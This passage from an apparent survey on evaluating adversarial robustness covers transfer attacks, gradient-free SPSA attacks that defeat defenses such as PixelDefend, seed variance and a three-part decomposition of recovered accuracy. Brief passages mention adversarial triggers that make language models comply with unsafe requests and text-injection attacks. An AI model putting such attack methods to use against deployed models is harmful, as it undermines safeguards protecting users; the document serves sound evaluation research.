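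Nakkiran's experiment was part of an argument about what adversarial examples are. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed that many of them exploit patterns in the data that predict the label but that people can't see. On their account, separately trained networks learn the same patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer. For their main evidence, they perturbed each training picture toward another class, labeled it as that class, and trained a new network on the results. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network did better than chance on ordinary test pictures, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the classes. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary $\ell_\infty$ PGD, the new network scored 23.7%. With his non-transferring perturbations it scored 2.5%, below the 10% chance level, because it had learned to match the visible content of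 the pictures to the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples were of this kind, and that the result strengthened the link between transfer and predictive patterns. The two sides mostly agree. Ordinary PGD finds both weaknesses that models share and weaknesses specific to one model, in proportions that depend on how the attacker searches.

### Attacks built on robust models

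Whether an attack transfers also depends on how the source model was trained. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) compared 36 network architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The transfer tests used eight of these models as sources and sixteen larger ones as targets, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, was designed to transfer between different types of network. It averages the gradient over darkened versions of the picture and carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table shows the targets' average accuracy.

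| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained targets look more robust than ordinary ones when the saved examples come from ordinary models, keeping 48.09% accuracy against 32.88%, but less robust when the examples come from adversarially trained models. For example, an adversarially trained DenseNet201 labeled 64.10% of the clean photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 46.60% on examples from an ordinary DenseNet121, a smaller network of the same family, and 6.85% on examples from an adversarially trained DenseNet121. Awad and colleagues also attacked the DenseNet201 directly on a larger set of photographs. Twenty steps of PGD with a budget of only 5/255 reduced its accuracy to 9.71%, so the 46.60% is a poor measure of its robustness.

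They suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on visible parts of objects, such as an ostrich's head and legs, and that attacks on these features work on any network that uses them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of maps showing which pixels influence the output for a few pictures.

These tests compared architectures rather than seeds, and their results show that changing the architecture can greatly affect transfer. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45% accuracy, but left an ordinary vision transformer, which has a very different design, at 53.05%. Failed transfer may therefore raise the measured accuracy of a defended model with a new architecture more than that of a copy of the source model retrained with a different seed.

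The older CIFAR-10 results seem to point the other way. An undefended network correctly labeled 79.7% of the examples that Mądry and colleagues built on their larger adversarially trained network, which was the same size, but 0.0% of those built on an undefended copy. Different perturbation budgets probably explain much of the disagreement between these results and those of Awad and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked at 8/255, and at that budget half of the PGD examples didn't fool even the network they were built on. Awad and colleagues trained at 2/255 and attacked at 16/255, which is more than enough to fool the source network and leaves ample room to fool the target too.

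Robust source models appear to have a more modest advantage at smaller perturbation budgets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks on ImageNet that don't use the target's gradients, with a budget of 4/255. Robust sources raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time on an undefended model but only 2.17% of the time on an adversarially trained model from 2020. At least part of that drop reflects real robustness, because models with high white-box robustness also tended to resist transferred attacks, as expected if they have fewer weaknesses of any kind. But a transferred attack can also fail just because the target differs from the source, so its failure alone doesn't show that the target is robust.

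Attacks also transfer unreliably between language models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) reported that adversarial triggers, strings of text that get a model to comply with unsafe requests, transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

### How failed transfer inflates robustness

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, have a name for the robustness that a weak attack appears to reveal. They call it obscurity, and define it as the model's true worst-case loss minus its loss under the attack in question. If each wrong label counts as a loss of 1, this is the same as the accuracy under that attack minus the worst-case accuracy:

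$$
\text{obscurity}(f,\text{attack})=A_{\text{attack}}(f,\varepsilon)-A_{\text{worst}}(f,\varepsilon).
$$

A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. Obscurity is relative to the attack, so it can vary widely between evaluations of the same model. Any stronger attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and therefore a lower bound on obscurity. If accuracy is 75% under the original attack and 10% under a better one, obscurity is at least 65 percentage points.

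Uesato and colleagues applied this to five defenses. They first repeated each defense's original type of evaluation under standardized conditions, which changed some published figures slightly. Then they tried a stronger attack.

| Defense | Dataset and budget | Original type of attack | Stronger attack | Obscurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% | over 65 points |
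| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | under 47% | over 0 points |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% | over 35 points |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |

PixelDefend cleans a picture before it reaches the classifier. It uses a generative model, trained to estimate how probable a picture is, and adjusts each pixel by up to 16 levels to make the picture more probable. Adversarial examples are assumed to be improbable pictures, so this should remove the perturbation. Its designers tried two kinds of attack. One computed gradients through the whole system, but the gradients shrank to almost nothing on the way back through the many steps of cleaning. The other transferred adversarial examples from the undefended classifier. The strongest attack they tried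 was a transferred one-step attack, under which PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy.

The stronger attack needed no gradients from the system. It estimated them from outputs, by a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA:

1. Choose a random pattern that marks each pixel value as up or down.
2. Shift the picture slightly according to the pattern, and then by the same amount in the opposite direction.
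3. Run the complete defended system on both versions and compare how close each comes to a wrong label.
4. Repeat with many patterns and average the results to estimate the direction that does most harm.
5. Take a step in that direction, bring the picture back within the budget, and start again.

This is slow, because each step requires many runs of an already slow defense, but it attacks the system the defender would actually use. Accuracy fell below 10%. Uesato and colleagues point out that a longer search might have lowered it further, so the slowness of attacking PixelDefend can itself obscure how vulnerable the defense is.

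The high-level guided denoiser is a clearer example because its gradients were always available. It is a neural network that removes perturbations before classification, and it won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers had no access to it. Its original "white-box" test was actually a transfer attack from the undefended classifier, and it barely reduced the defended model's accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell from 75% to 0%. They conclude that a model with no robustness can score anywhere from zero to its clean accuracy on transferred examples, depending on how similar it is to the source model.

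Adversarial training did much better. Uesato and colleagues had expected this because the method does not hide the gradients. SPSA left 51% accuracy, more than the 47% that PGD left, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of all the pictures. A third method could still find more adversarial examples, but these two very different searches gave nearly the same result.

PixelDefend and the denoiser leave the classifier's weights alone, so none of their obscurity comes from retraining. Their filters change how the system responds to small perturbations, so the saved examples are no longer tailored to it. New weights can have the same effect without any filter. A researcher could add a component that returns every picture unchanged, retrain the classifier with a new seed, and call the result a defense. This model is just the same classifier trained with a second seed, yet on the saved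 examples in the invented test set it would score 70% where the source scored 0%. That gain would be entirely obscurity, because a direct attack would reduce the new model to 0% as well.

A retrained defense can gain far more accuracy than a second seed does and still offer no robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained some networks on one-step adversarial examples, which takes less computation than training on PGD. These networks learned to handle little beyond the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step attack produces. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller network under seven-step PGD.

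| Training of the target | Examples from an undefended copy | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| On one-step examples | 66.3% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 78.1% | 47.1% |

Training on one-step attacks looks nearly as good as training on PGD when the networks are tested on adversarial examples made for another network, but it gives no protection against a white-box attack. The larger network also scored 56.5% on the transferred examples and 0.0% under the white-box attack. New weights alone can't account for the scores on transferred examples, because the undefended copies kept only 6.6% and 0.0%. One-step training changed the networks enough that the saved perturbations often failed, but new ones were just as easy to find.

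## How much robustness varies from one training seed to another

Suppose one defense scores 45% under attack and another scores 48%. If researchers trained each network only once, the three-point gain may be an accident. Failed transfer shifts the average score of retrained networks on saved examples, but individual networks also scatter around that average. Measured accuracy has three sources of random variation: the training seed, the random choices the attack makes, and the particular pictures in the test set. If they are independent, their variances add:

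$$
\text{standard error of one score}=\sqrt{s_{\text{train}}^2+s_{\text{attack}}^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.
$$

Here $s_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between networks trained with different seeds, $s_{\text{attack}}$ is that between runs of the attack on one network, $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of test pictures. Because of the squares, the largest source of variation dominates, so reducing one of the others has little effect.

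### A finite test set

The last term is the easiest to calculate because it needs no extra runs. For a model with 45% accuracy, the standard error on 1,000 pictures is $\sqrt{0.45\times0.55/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. It is 5 points on 100 pictures and 0.5 points on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar pictures.

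The formula is unreliable near 0%. If an undefended network gets all 1,000 attacked pictures wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the network might get a few of the next 1,000 right. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for the network's accuracy under attack.

Testing two networks on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. If only network A is right on a share $a$ of the pictures, and only network B on a share $b$, the standard error of the difference is

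$$
\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}.
$$

With $a=9\%$, $b=6\%$ and 1,000 pictures, the three-point difference has a standard error of 1.2 points. It would be 2.2 points if each network were tested on a separate set of pictures. But these standard errors apply only to the comparison between the two trained networks. Even with a million test pictures, a researcher couldn't tell whether A's recipe is better than B's or whether A had a lucky seed.

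### Comparing two recipes

To compare recipes, a researcher has to train several networks with each. Let $z_1,\dots,z_k$ be the scores from $k$ training seeds and $\bar z$ their average. The standard deviation between seeds is

$$
s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_i-\bar z)^2}.
$$

The average of $k$ runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$. If two recipes have the same spread and $k$ seeds each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

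$$
s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.
$$

If the standard deviation across seeds is $s=1.5$ points and each recipe is run once, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is 2.1 points. Two equally good recipes would then differ by three points or more, in either direction, about one time in six. With five seeds per recipe, the standard error falls to 0.95 points, and a three-point gain becomes hard to explain by chance. For a gain $g$ to equal two standard errors, each recipe needs $8s^2/g^2$ seeds, or 18 for a gain of one point.

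These figures treat $s$ as known. Researchers usually have to estimate it from the same few runs, so they need a wider margin. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses the standard correction, a $t$-interval, for a text classifier trained with four seeds:

$$
\bar z\pm t_{0.975,\,k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}.
$$

The multiplier $t$ grows quickly as the number of runs falls. A 95% interval extends 0.7 standard deviations to either side of the average with ten runs, 1.2 with five, 2.5 with three and 9 with two. The classifier's evaluation covers three test suites, and the calculation correctly averages each seed's scores across them first, because testing four networks on three suites gives twelve scores but only four independent training runs.

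### Adversarially trained image classifiers

When adversarial training works normally, scores under AutoAttack usually vary by less than a point between seeds. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used ten-step PGD to train a mid-sized network three times on CIFAR-10 and three times on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 46.95% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points, and 23.78% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used one-step adversarial training on a larger network, also with three seeds, and reported standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.9 points where training succeeded.

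The spread is similar for sparse attacks, which may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), four training methods had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs.

The 1.5 points in the worked example is therefore pessimistic for stable training, though three runs are too few to rule it out. When three runs give a standard deviation of 0.54, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.3 to 3.4.

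Even a spread of a few tenths of a point casts doubt on many published gains. The next table compares two training methods from *Time-Efficient Evaluation* on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM is an existing one-step form of adversarial training, and N-AAER adds a penalty meant to keep that training from failing. The standard errors follow from the reported standard deviations over three seeds.

| Budget | N-FGSM | N-AAER | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
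|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.68 ± 0.25 | 22.93 ± 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 12/255 | 14.57 ± 0.09 | 14.73 ± 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 16/255 | 10.30 ± 0.14 | 10.35 ± 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 32/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 3.46 ± 0.14 | 3.46 | 0.08 |

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes the improvement as consistent, but at the three smaller budgets the gain is at most 1.6 standard errors. With three seeds per method, it would need to be nearly three standard errors to be statistically significant. At 32/255 the benefit is clear, because N-FGSM failed in every run.

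A gain of the same size can be convincing if the runs agree more closely. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a new fast method with 27.15% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 0.25 points higher than a slower multi-step method. The new method's spread across seeds is 0.04 points. If the slower method varies as little, seed variation can hardly explain the gain. The gain could still depend on which images are in the test set, since 0.25 points is only 25 images out of 10,000.

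Standard deviations are less informative when training sometimes collapses, as one-step training can. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast adversarial training methods, found standard deviations on CIFAR-10 of 25.27 points for ELLE and 5.33 for FGSM-RS. Other methods stayed close to their averages. A method that scores 50% in half its runs and 0% in the rest has an average of 25% and a standard deviation of about 25 points, yet no run scores near 25%. It is more useful to report how often training collapses, along with the average and spread of the successful runs. A standard deviation near zero doesn't rule out collapse. In *Entropy Gap*, ordinary one-step training at a budget of 10/255 gave 0.00% accuracy with no variation, because every run had collapsed.

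All these scores come from attacks built separately for each network. On a saved set of adversarial examples, a new seed also changes how well the perturbations transfer, so the spread in scores across retrained networks could be quite different. Researchers have to measure that spread on the saved set.

### Repeated attacks on one network

Papers sometimes report a very small error for an accuracy because they repeated only the attack. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four attack seeds on each of four fixed networks. The standard deviations ranged from 0.000 to 0.018 points, which is at most about two pictures in 10,000. The accuracy of one network, a WideResNet-28-10, was 62.82% and varied by 0.016 points. *Entropy Gap* found that the accuracy of the same architecture varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points when the training seed changed, at least 25 times as much.

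AutoAttack's results vary so little because its other three attacks usually make up for an unlucky start in one. Attacks that use less computation vary more. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that uses a limited number of queries to the target classifier to estimate useful changes to a picture. They ran it with three seeds on eleven fixed classifiers and 1,000 pictures. Accuracy under attack varied by up to 1.2 points for a single classifier, but the average over all eleven varied by at most 0.3 points because the errors partly canceled.

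Testing on a saved set doesn't reveal this variation, because every later test reuses the same random choices. A second set built with a new attack seed could change the scores of all the networks together. The evaluator has to build several sets to find out how large that change is.

### Certified robustness

The largest reported differences between seeds come from attempts to prove mathematically that networks are robust. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds.

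Le and Cao then ran the first 100 test pictures of each dataset through α,β-CROWN, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change a network's answer. The program calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over all allowed perturbations. If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. A picture counted as certified only if the program found a proof within five minutes. The certified share is therefore a lower bound on the share of pictures whose answer is stable, and the share that withstands an attack is an upper bound.

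| Dataset | Budget | Average certified | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% |
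| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

On MNIST, the best and worst of the ten networks were 83 points apart in certified robustness. Ordinary accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars pictures. For comparison, Le and Cao cite Picard (2021), in which the accuracy of 50 networks on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5.

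The contrast with accuracy is partly a result of the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached a threshold, 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on Mars, which forced the accuracies to be nearly equal. The networks may therefore have trained for different lengths of time, which could affect their robustness.

The choice of budget matters even more. On MNIST, the average certified share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as the budget rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If each network's certified share falls at a similar rate, a standard deviation of 28.9 points means that the networks differ by about 0.001 in the budget they can withstand, which is about a seventh of the 0.007 budget. A similar calculation for the Mars networks at 0.0009 also gives about a seventh. An evaluator who tests at one fixed budget in the range where the certified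 share falls steeply will still see very different scores, but the same networks would look much more alike at a budget where almost all pictures are certified, or almost none.

Le and Cao compared their standard deviations with the largest gain claimed in each of 11 papers on certified robustness. These gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. On both datasets, the peak standard deviation was larger than every gain. Because they had only ten networks, Le and Cao also tested whether the true standard deviation exceeded the two largest gains. The evidence that it did was overwhelming for MNIST. For Mars, the test supported a standard deviation above 8.5 points ($p=0.046$) but not above 9.85 ($p=0.17$).

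The Mars result depends on the one budget with the largest spread. At the other five budgets the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 claimed gains are larger than that. Either result is also hard to apply to the papers, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while papers on certified robustness typically use methods designed to make proofs easier, often with larger networks. Those methods may well give more consistent results. Le and Cao have a strong case for repeated training runs in such papers, but they haven't shown that the 11 gains are due to chance.

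### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

A developer with ten trained networks could use the most robust one. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that the chosen network may not be the most robust on new pictures. The first objection applies to claims about a recipe. If five runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best will on average be 1.7 points above the mean, so comparing the best of five with a single run of another recipe can show a gain even when the two recipes are equally robust. A developer who needs only one good network can reasonably choose the best, provided it is still more robust than the others on pictures that weren't used to choose it.

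Le and Cao checked this by splitting their 100 pictures into two halves and correlating the networks' scores on one half with their scores on the other. For ordinary accuracy, they cite a correlation of only 3.1% from Jordan (2023), meaning that networks that did better on one set of pictures did hardly any better on another.

On MNIST the lowest correlation was 96.6%, so the robust networks were robust on both halves. On Mars the lowest was 31.1%. These figures come from the paper's table and agree with its main results, but its discussion of related work gives 96.3% and 45.5% instead. The table lists 45.5% for a different Mars budget and doesn't contain 96.3%.

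Ten networks are too few to estimate a weak correlation precisely. The 31.1% correlation has a 95% interval from about −40% to 79%, so the apparent changes from one Mars budget to the next could be chance. The MNIST correlations are high enough to be convincing even with ten networks.

The small test set probably explains much of the spread on Mars. With 100 pictures and certified shares between 48% and 77%, test-set noise alone could produce a standard deviation of 4.2 to 5.0 points, close to the observed 4.9 to 6.3. The actual noise should be somewhat smaller, because all ten networks were tested on the same pictures. Le and Cao doubt that more test data would reduce the variation much. That seems right for MNIST, where test-set noise is at most 5 points out of 28.9, but a larger test set would probably help a lot for most of the Mars budgets.

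### Fine-tuned language models

A new seed changes less in fine-tuning than in training from random weights, because fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned from a large body of text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of many sizes for tasks such as recognizing spam, then attacked them by adding short strings of text to the inputs. They used at least three random seeds for each model size and plotted the median success rate of the attack, with a band from the lowest to the highest result.

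Larger models were often harder to attack, but the trend was noisy. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. A single run per size could easily have suggested a simpler pattern. The bands span the lowest and highest of three runs, so if the runs are independent, a fourth has only a 50% chance of falling inside them. The bands also leave out any variation from pretraining, because all the models of a given size started from the same pretrained network.

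Howe and colleagues instead used Wilson intervals for a separate task, in which chat models had to refuse harmful requests. Those intervals measure uncertainty from the limited number of test requests and don't include variation between seeds, so they can't be compared directly with the bands for the classifiers.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares two models fine-tuned with the same recipe but different seeds. Attacks that inject text succeeded 31.2% of the time on one and 29.5% on the other, and the paper treats differences between models smaller than this 1.7-point gap as indistinguishable from seed noise. That is a sensible minimum, but a larger difference could still be noise, because two more models trained with the same recipe would have about an even chance of differing by more than 1.7 points.

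## Splitting the recovered accuracy into three parts

An evaluator who wants to know how much of the recovered accuracy comes from a defense needs four scores. All but chance level come from running models on the same saved set of adversarial examples:

- $A$ is the accuracy of the undefended source model, on which the attacker built the examples.
- $C$ is chance level.
- $S$ is the average accuracy of several second seeds.
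- $D$ is the accuracy of the defended model, averaged over several training runs if possible.

Recovered accuracy is $D-A$. Adding and subtracting $C$ and $S$ leaves the total unchanged and divides it into three parts:

$$
D-A=\underbrace{(C-A)}_{\text{chance part}}+\underbrace{(S-C)}_{\text{retraining part}}+\underbrace{(D-S)}_{\text{defense part}}.
$$

In an invented example with ten equal classes, the source model scores 2%, the second seeds average 35% and the defended model scores 45%.

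| Part | Calculation | Points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10 − 2 | 8 | 19% |
| Retraining | 35 − 10 | 25 | 58% |
| Defense | 45 − 35 | 10 | 23% |
| Recovered accuracy | 45 − 2 | 43 | 100% |

New weights take an ordinary network 25 points above chance level, and only the last 10 of the 43 points depend on the defense.

The chance part measures how far the source model's accuracy falls below chance. It doesn't count lucky guesses. Counting them would require the guessing correction, which makes an assumption about how wrong answers spread across the labels.

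No published paper seems to divide recovered accuracy this way. The equation holds for any four numbers, so whether the parts are informative depends on the models and the attack that produced those numbers.

### Error bars

Suppose the evaluator trains five second seeds and five defended models, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the defense part is $4\sqrt{2/5}=2.5$ points. With ten runs and two averages to estimate, the $t$-distribution has eight degrees of freedom and its 95% multiplier is 2.31. The defense part is therefore 10 ± 5.8 points. The defense probably helps on this saved set, but it could add from about 4 to 16 points.

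If the evaluator trained the defended model only once and assumed the same spread, the margin would grow to 12.2 points, too wide to rule out that the defense adds nothing, even with five second seeds.

The retraining part is 25 ± 5.0 points. Its uncertainty comes only from the second seeds, because chance level is exact. Errors in $S$ affect the retraining and defense parts in opposite directions. If the five second seeds happened to average 3 points too high, the retraining part would be 3 points too large and the defense part 3 points too small, while the recovered accuracy would stay at 43.

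These margins apply to one source model and one saved set. To generalize about saved sets, the evaluator would have to repeat the comparison with several source models.

They also assume that defended and undefended networks vary equally between seeds. If they don't, the standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{s_S^2}{k_S}+\frac{s_D^2}{k_D}},
$$

where $s_S$ and $s_D$ are the two standard deviations and $k_S$ and $k_D$ are the numbers of runs.

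The spread across seeds can differ greatly between methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods for making openly released models resist harmful fine-tuning. At one attack setting, RepNoise had the better harmful score with the first seed, 15.74 against 27.47 (lower is better). BECON was better with the other two seeds and on average, 25.55 against 32.33. The standard deviation was 14.84 points for RepNoise and 1.66 for BECON. The formula gives a standard error of 8.6 points for the 6.8-point difference between the averages, so the three seeds cast doubt on the first seed's ranking but don't establish the opposite one.

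### Negative parts in published results

Mądry and colleagues published nearly all the numbers needed for an approximate split. They tested defended and undefended CIFAR-10 networks on seven-step PGD examples generated on a separately trained undefended copy. In the table, $C$ is 10% and $A$ is the white-box score of an undefended network trained the same way as that copy. This score should be close to the copy's own.

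| Defended network | $A$ | $S$ | $D$ | Chance part | Retraining part | Defense part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, one-step training | 1.2 | 6.6 | 66.3 | 8.8 | −3.4 | 59.7 |
| Smaller, PGD training | 1.2 | 6.6 | 78.1 | 8.8 | −3.4 | 71.5 |
| Larger, one-step training | 4.1 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 5.9 | −10.0 | 56.5 |
| Larger, PGD training | 4.1 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 5.9 | −10.0 | 86.0 |

The retraining part is negative in every row because the attack transferred so well that the second seed scored below chance. For the larger network with PGD training, the defense part is 86.0 points although the recovered accuracy is only 81.9. A percentage share would then be 105%, so it is better to report the parts in points. Each score also comes from a single network, which leaves no way to calculate error bars. (A large defense part doesn't establish robustness either, as the failure of one-step training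 under white-box attack shows.)

When $S$ is below chance, a useless defense can appear to help. On the larger network's saved set, a classifier that always answers "frog" would score 10% and have a defense part of 10 points. The evaluator should therefore compare $D$ with the higher of $S$ and $C$. When $S$ is below $C$, the chance and retraining parts are also easier to interpret if they are combined into $S-A$, the accuracy that new weights recover without a defense.

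The retraining part can also shrink when the attacker uses more source models. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers retraining with a new seed as a defense by itself. Attacks built on a single model with a different seed still transferred, and with more source models they approached the strength of attacks built directly on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend examples that fool several source models at once. An evaluator who uses them should expect a lower $S$ and perhaps a negative retraining part.

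They also advise researchers to check whether a proposed defense stops attacks from transferring. An undefended model retrained from a second seed provides a baseline for this check, since retraining alone may stop many attacks from transferring.

The chance part is negative if the attack leaves the source model's accuracy above chance. In *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026) describe a system that monitors a deployed classifier and starts adversarial training when its accuracy drops by more than 5%. They tested it on MNIST with a one-step attack. The table shows the results where training and the attack used the same budget.

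| Budget | Source model | Defended model, same examples | Recovered accuracy | Defended model, new examples built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 94.56% | 30.20 | 92.42% |
| 0.20 | 48.36% | 92.86% | 44.50 | 88.57% |
| 0.25 | 33.43% | 89.40% | 55.97 | 83.27% |

Recovered accuracy rises with the budget even though the defended model becomes less accurate, because the source model's accuracy falls faster. At the largest budget, the chance part is about $10-33.43=-23.43$ points, so retraining and the defense together account for 79.40 points. Here, too, it makes more sense to leave out chance level and divide the recovered accuracy into $S-A$ and $D-S$.

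Bouras and colleagues didn't test an undefended retrained model, so their results don't give $S$. New one-step examples built on the defended model lowered its accuracy by only another 6 points at the largest budget. That suggests adversarial training did more than give the model different weights from the source's, on which the saved perturbations were built, although a one-step attack is a weak test.

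This defended model started from the source model's weights, so a model trained from scratch with a second seed might be a poor comparison. *Renofeation* (2020) reports that attacks built on a pretrained network often fooled fine-tuned versions of it, while retrained networks resisted them. Across five training methods and five datasets, the attack succeeded less often the further a network was from the pretrained one. A model trained from scratch would probably recover more accuracy than one trained for 20 more rounds from the source's weights, so using it as the comparison would make the retraining part too large and the defense part too small.

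*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) examines a defense that combines models trained on transformed pictures. It compares one MNIST model trained on the original pictures with 14 others, each trained on a differently transformed version of the same data. On average, 49.53% of the one-step adversarial examples built on the original model also fooled the others. The rest did not, which could be due to the transformed training data, the new weights from retraining, or both. Training another model on the original pictures with a new seed would help separate the two effects.

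### The nearest precedent

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, came close to measuring the defense part. They tested nine defenses published since 2018 against attackers who didn't know the target's weights. For each defense $i$, they calculated

$$
A_i=D_i-V,
$$

where $D_i$ is the accuracy of the defense and $V$ is the accuracy of an undefended network under the same type of attack. (Their $A_i$ is an improvement, not the source model's accuracy.)

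In the simpler of their two attacks, the attacker trains a small "synthetic" network on the same training pictures as the target, builds adversarial examples on it, and applies them to every defense. The examples don't come from the undefended network, so $V$ corresponds to $S$ rather than to the source model's score. On CIFAR-10, however, the undefended network was much deeper than the synthetic one, so $V$ includes the effect of a different architecture as well as the different weights a second seed would have.

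Their main results come from a stronger attack that adapts to the defense. The attacker submits training images to the defense, records its answers, and trains a synthetic network to reproduce them. Each defense therefore faces a different set of examples, as does the undefended network. Subtracting $V$ still shows how much better the defense does than no defense, but it no longer compares models on the same saved set.

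Under this attack, seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 points on CIFAR-10. Seven also gained less than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, though not the same seven. Mahmood and colleagues called such gains marginal. They suggested that a defense should gain at least 25 points when the undefended network scores about 40%, so that the attack fails more than half the time. This is a reasonable practical standard, but it doesn't test whether a smaller gain is real.

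The results also belong to their time. The study covers defenses from the period before 2021 and says little about later ones.

The value of comparing a defense with an undefended network is clearer under the simpler attack. The journal version of *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the undefended CIFAR-10 network kept between 38% and 46% accuracy on untargeted examples from four of the six attack methods, including PGD, at a budget of about 13/255. ADP, a defense that trains three networks together to make their predictions more diverse, scored 48.5% on the PGD examples, only 3.0 points more than the undefended network.

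Assuming PGD reduced the synthetic network to 0%, which is plausible, the recovered accuracy would be 48.5 points. Of these, 10 would come from chance, 3.0 from the defense, and the remaining 35.5 from new weights and a different architecture. Anyone who compared ADP only with the synthetic network would attribute nearly all of the recovered accuracy to the defense.

### Unequal clean accuracy

A defense can lower accuracy on attacked pictures just by making the classifier worse at ordinary ones. Let $D_0$ and $S_0$ be the clean accuracies of the defended model and the second seeds. The defense part then has two components:

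$$
D-S=\underbrace{(D_0-S_0)}_{\text{change in clean accuracy}}+\underbrace{\big[(S_0-S)-(D_0-D)\big]}_{\text{reduction in damage from the attack}}.
$$

Suppose the second seeds in the invented example have 95% clean accuracy and the defended model has 87%. The attack lowers the second seeds' accuracy by 60 points and the defended model's by 42. The defense therefore reduces the damage by 18 points but loses 8 points of clean accuracy, so the defense part is 10 points.

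The next table compares several defenses with the undefended network, using results from the simpler attack of Mahmood and colleagues. PGD and C&W are untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The first row gives the undefended network's accuracy, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

| Classifier | Clean pictures | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 45.5% | 92.3% |
| Three diverse networks (ADP) | +1.5 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
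| Modified JPEG compression | −21.5 | +1.4 | −24.8 |
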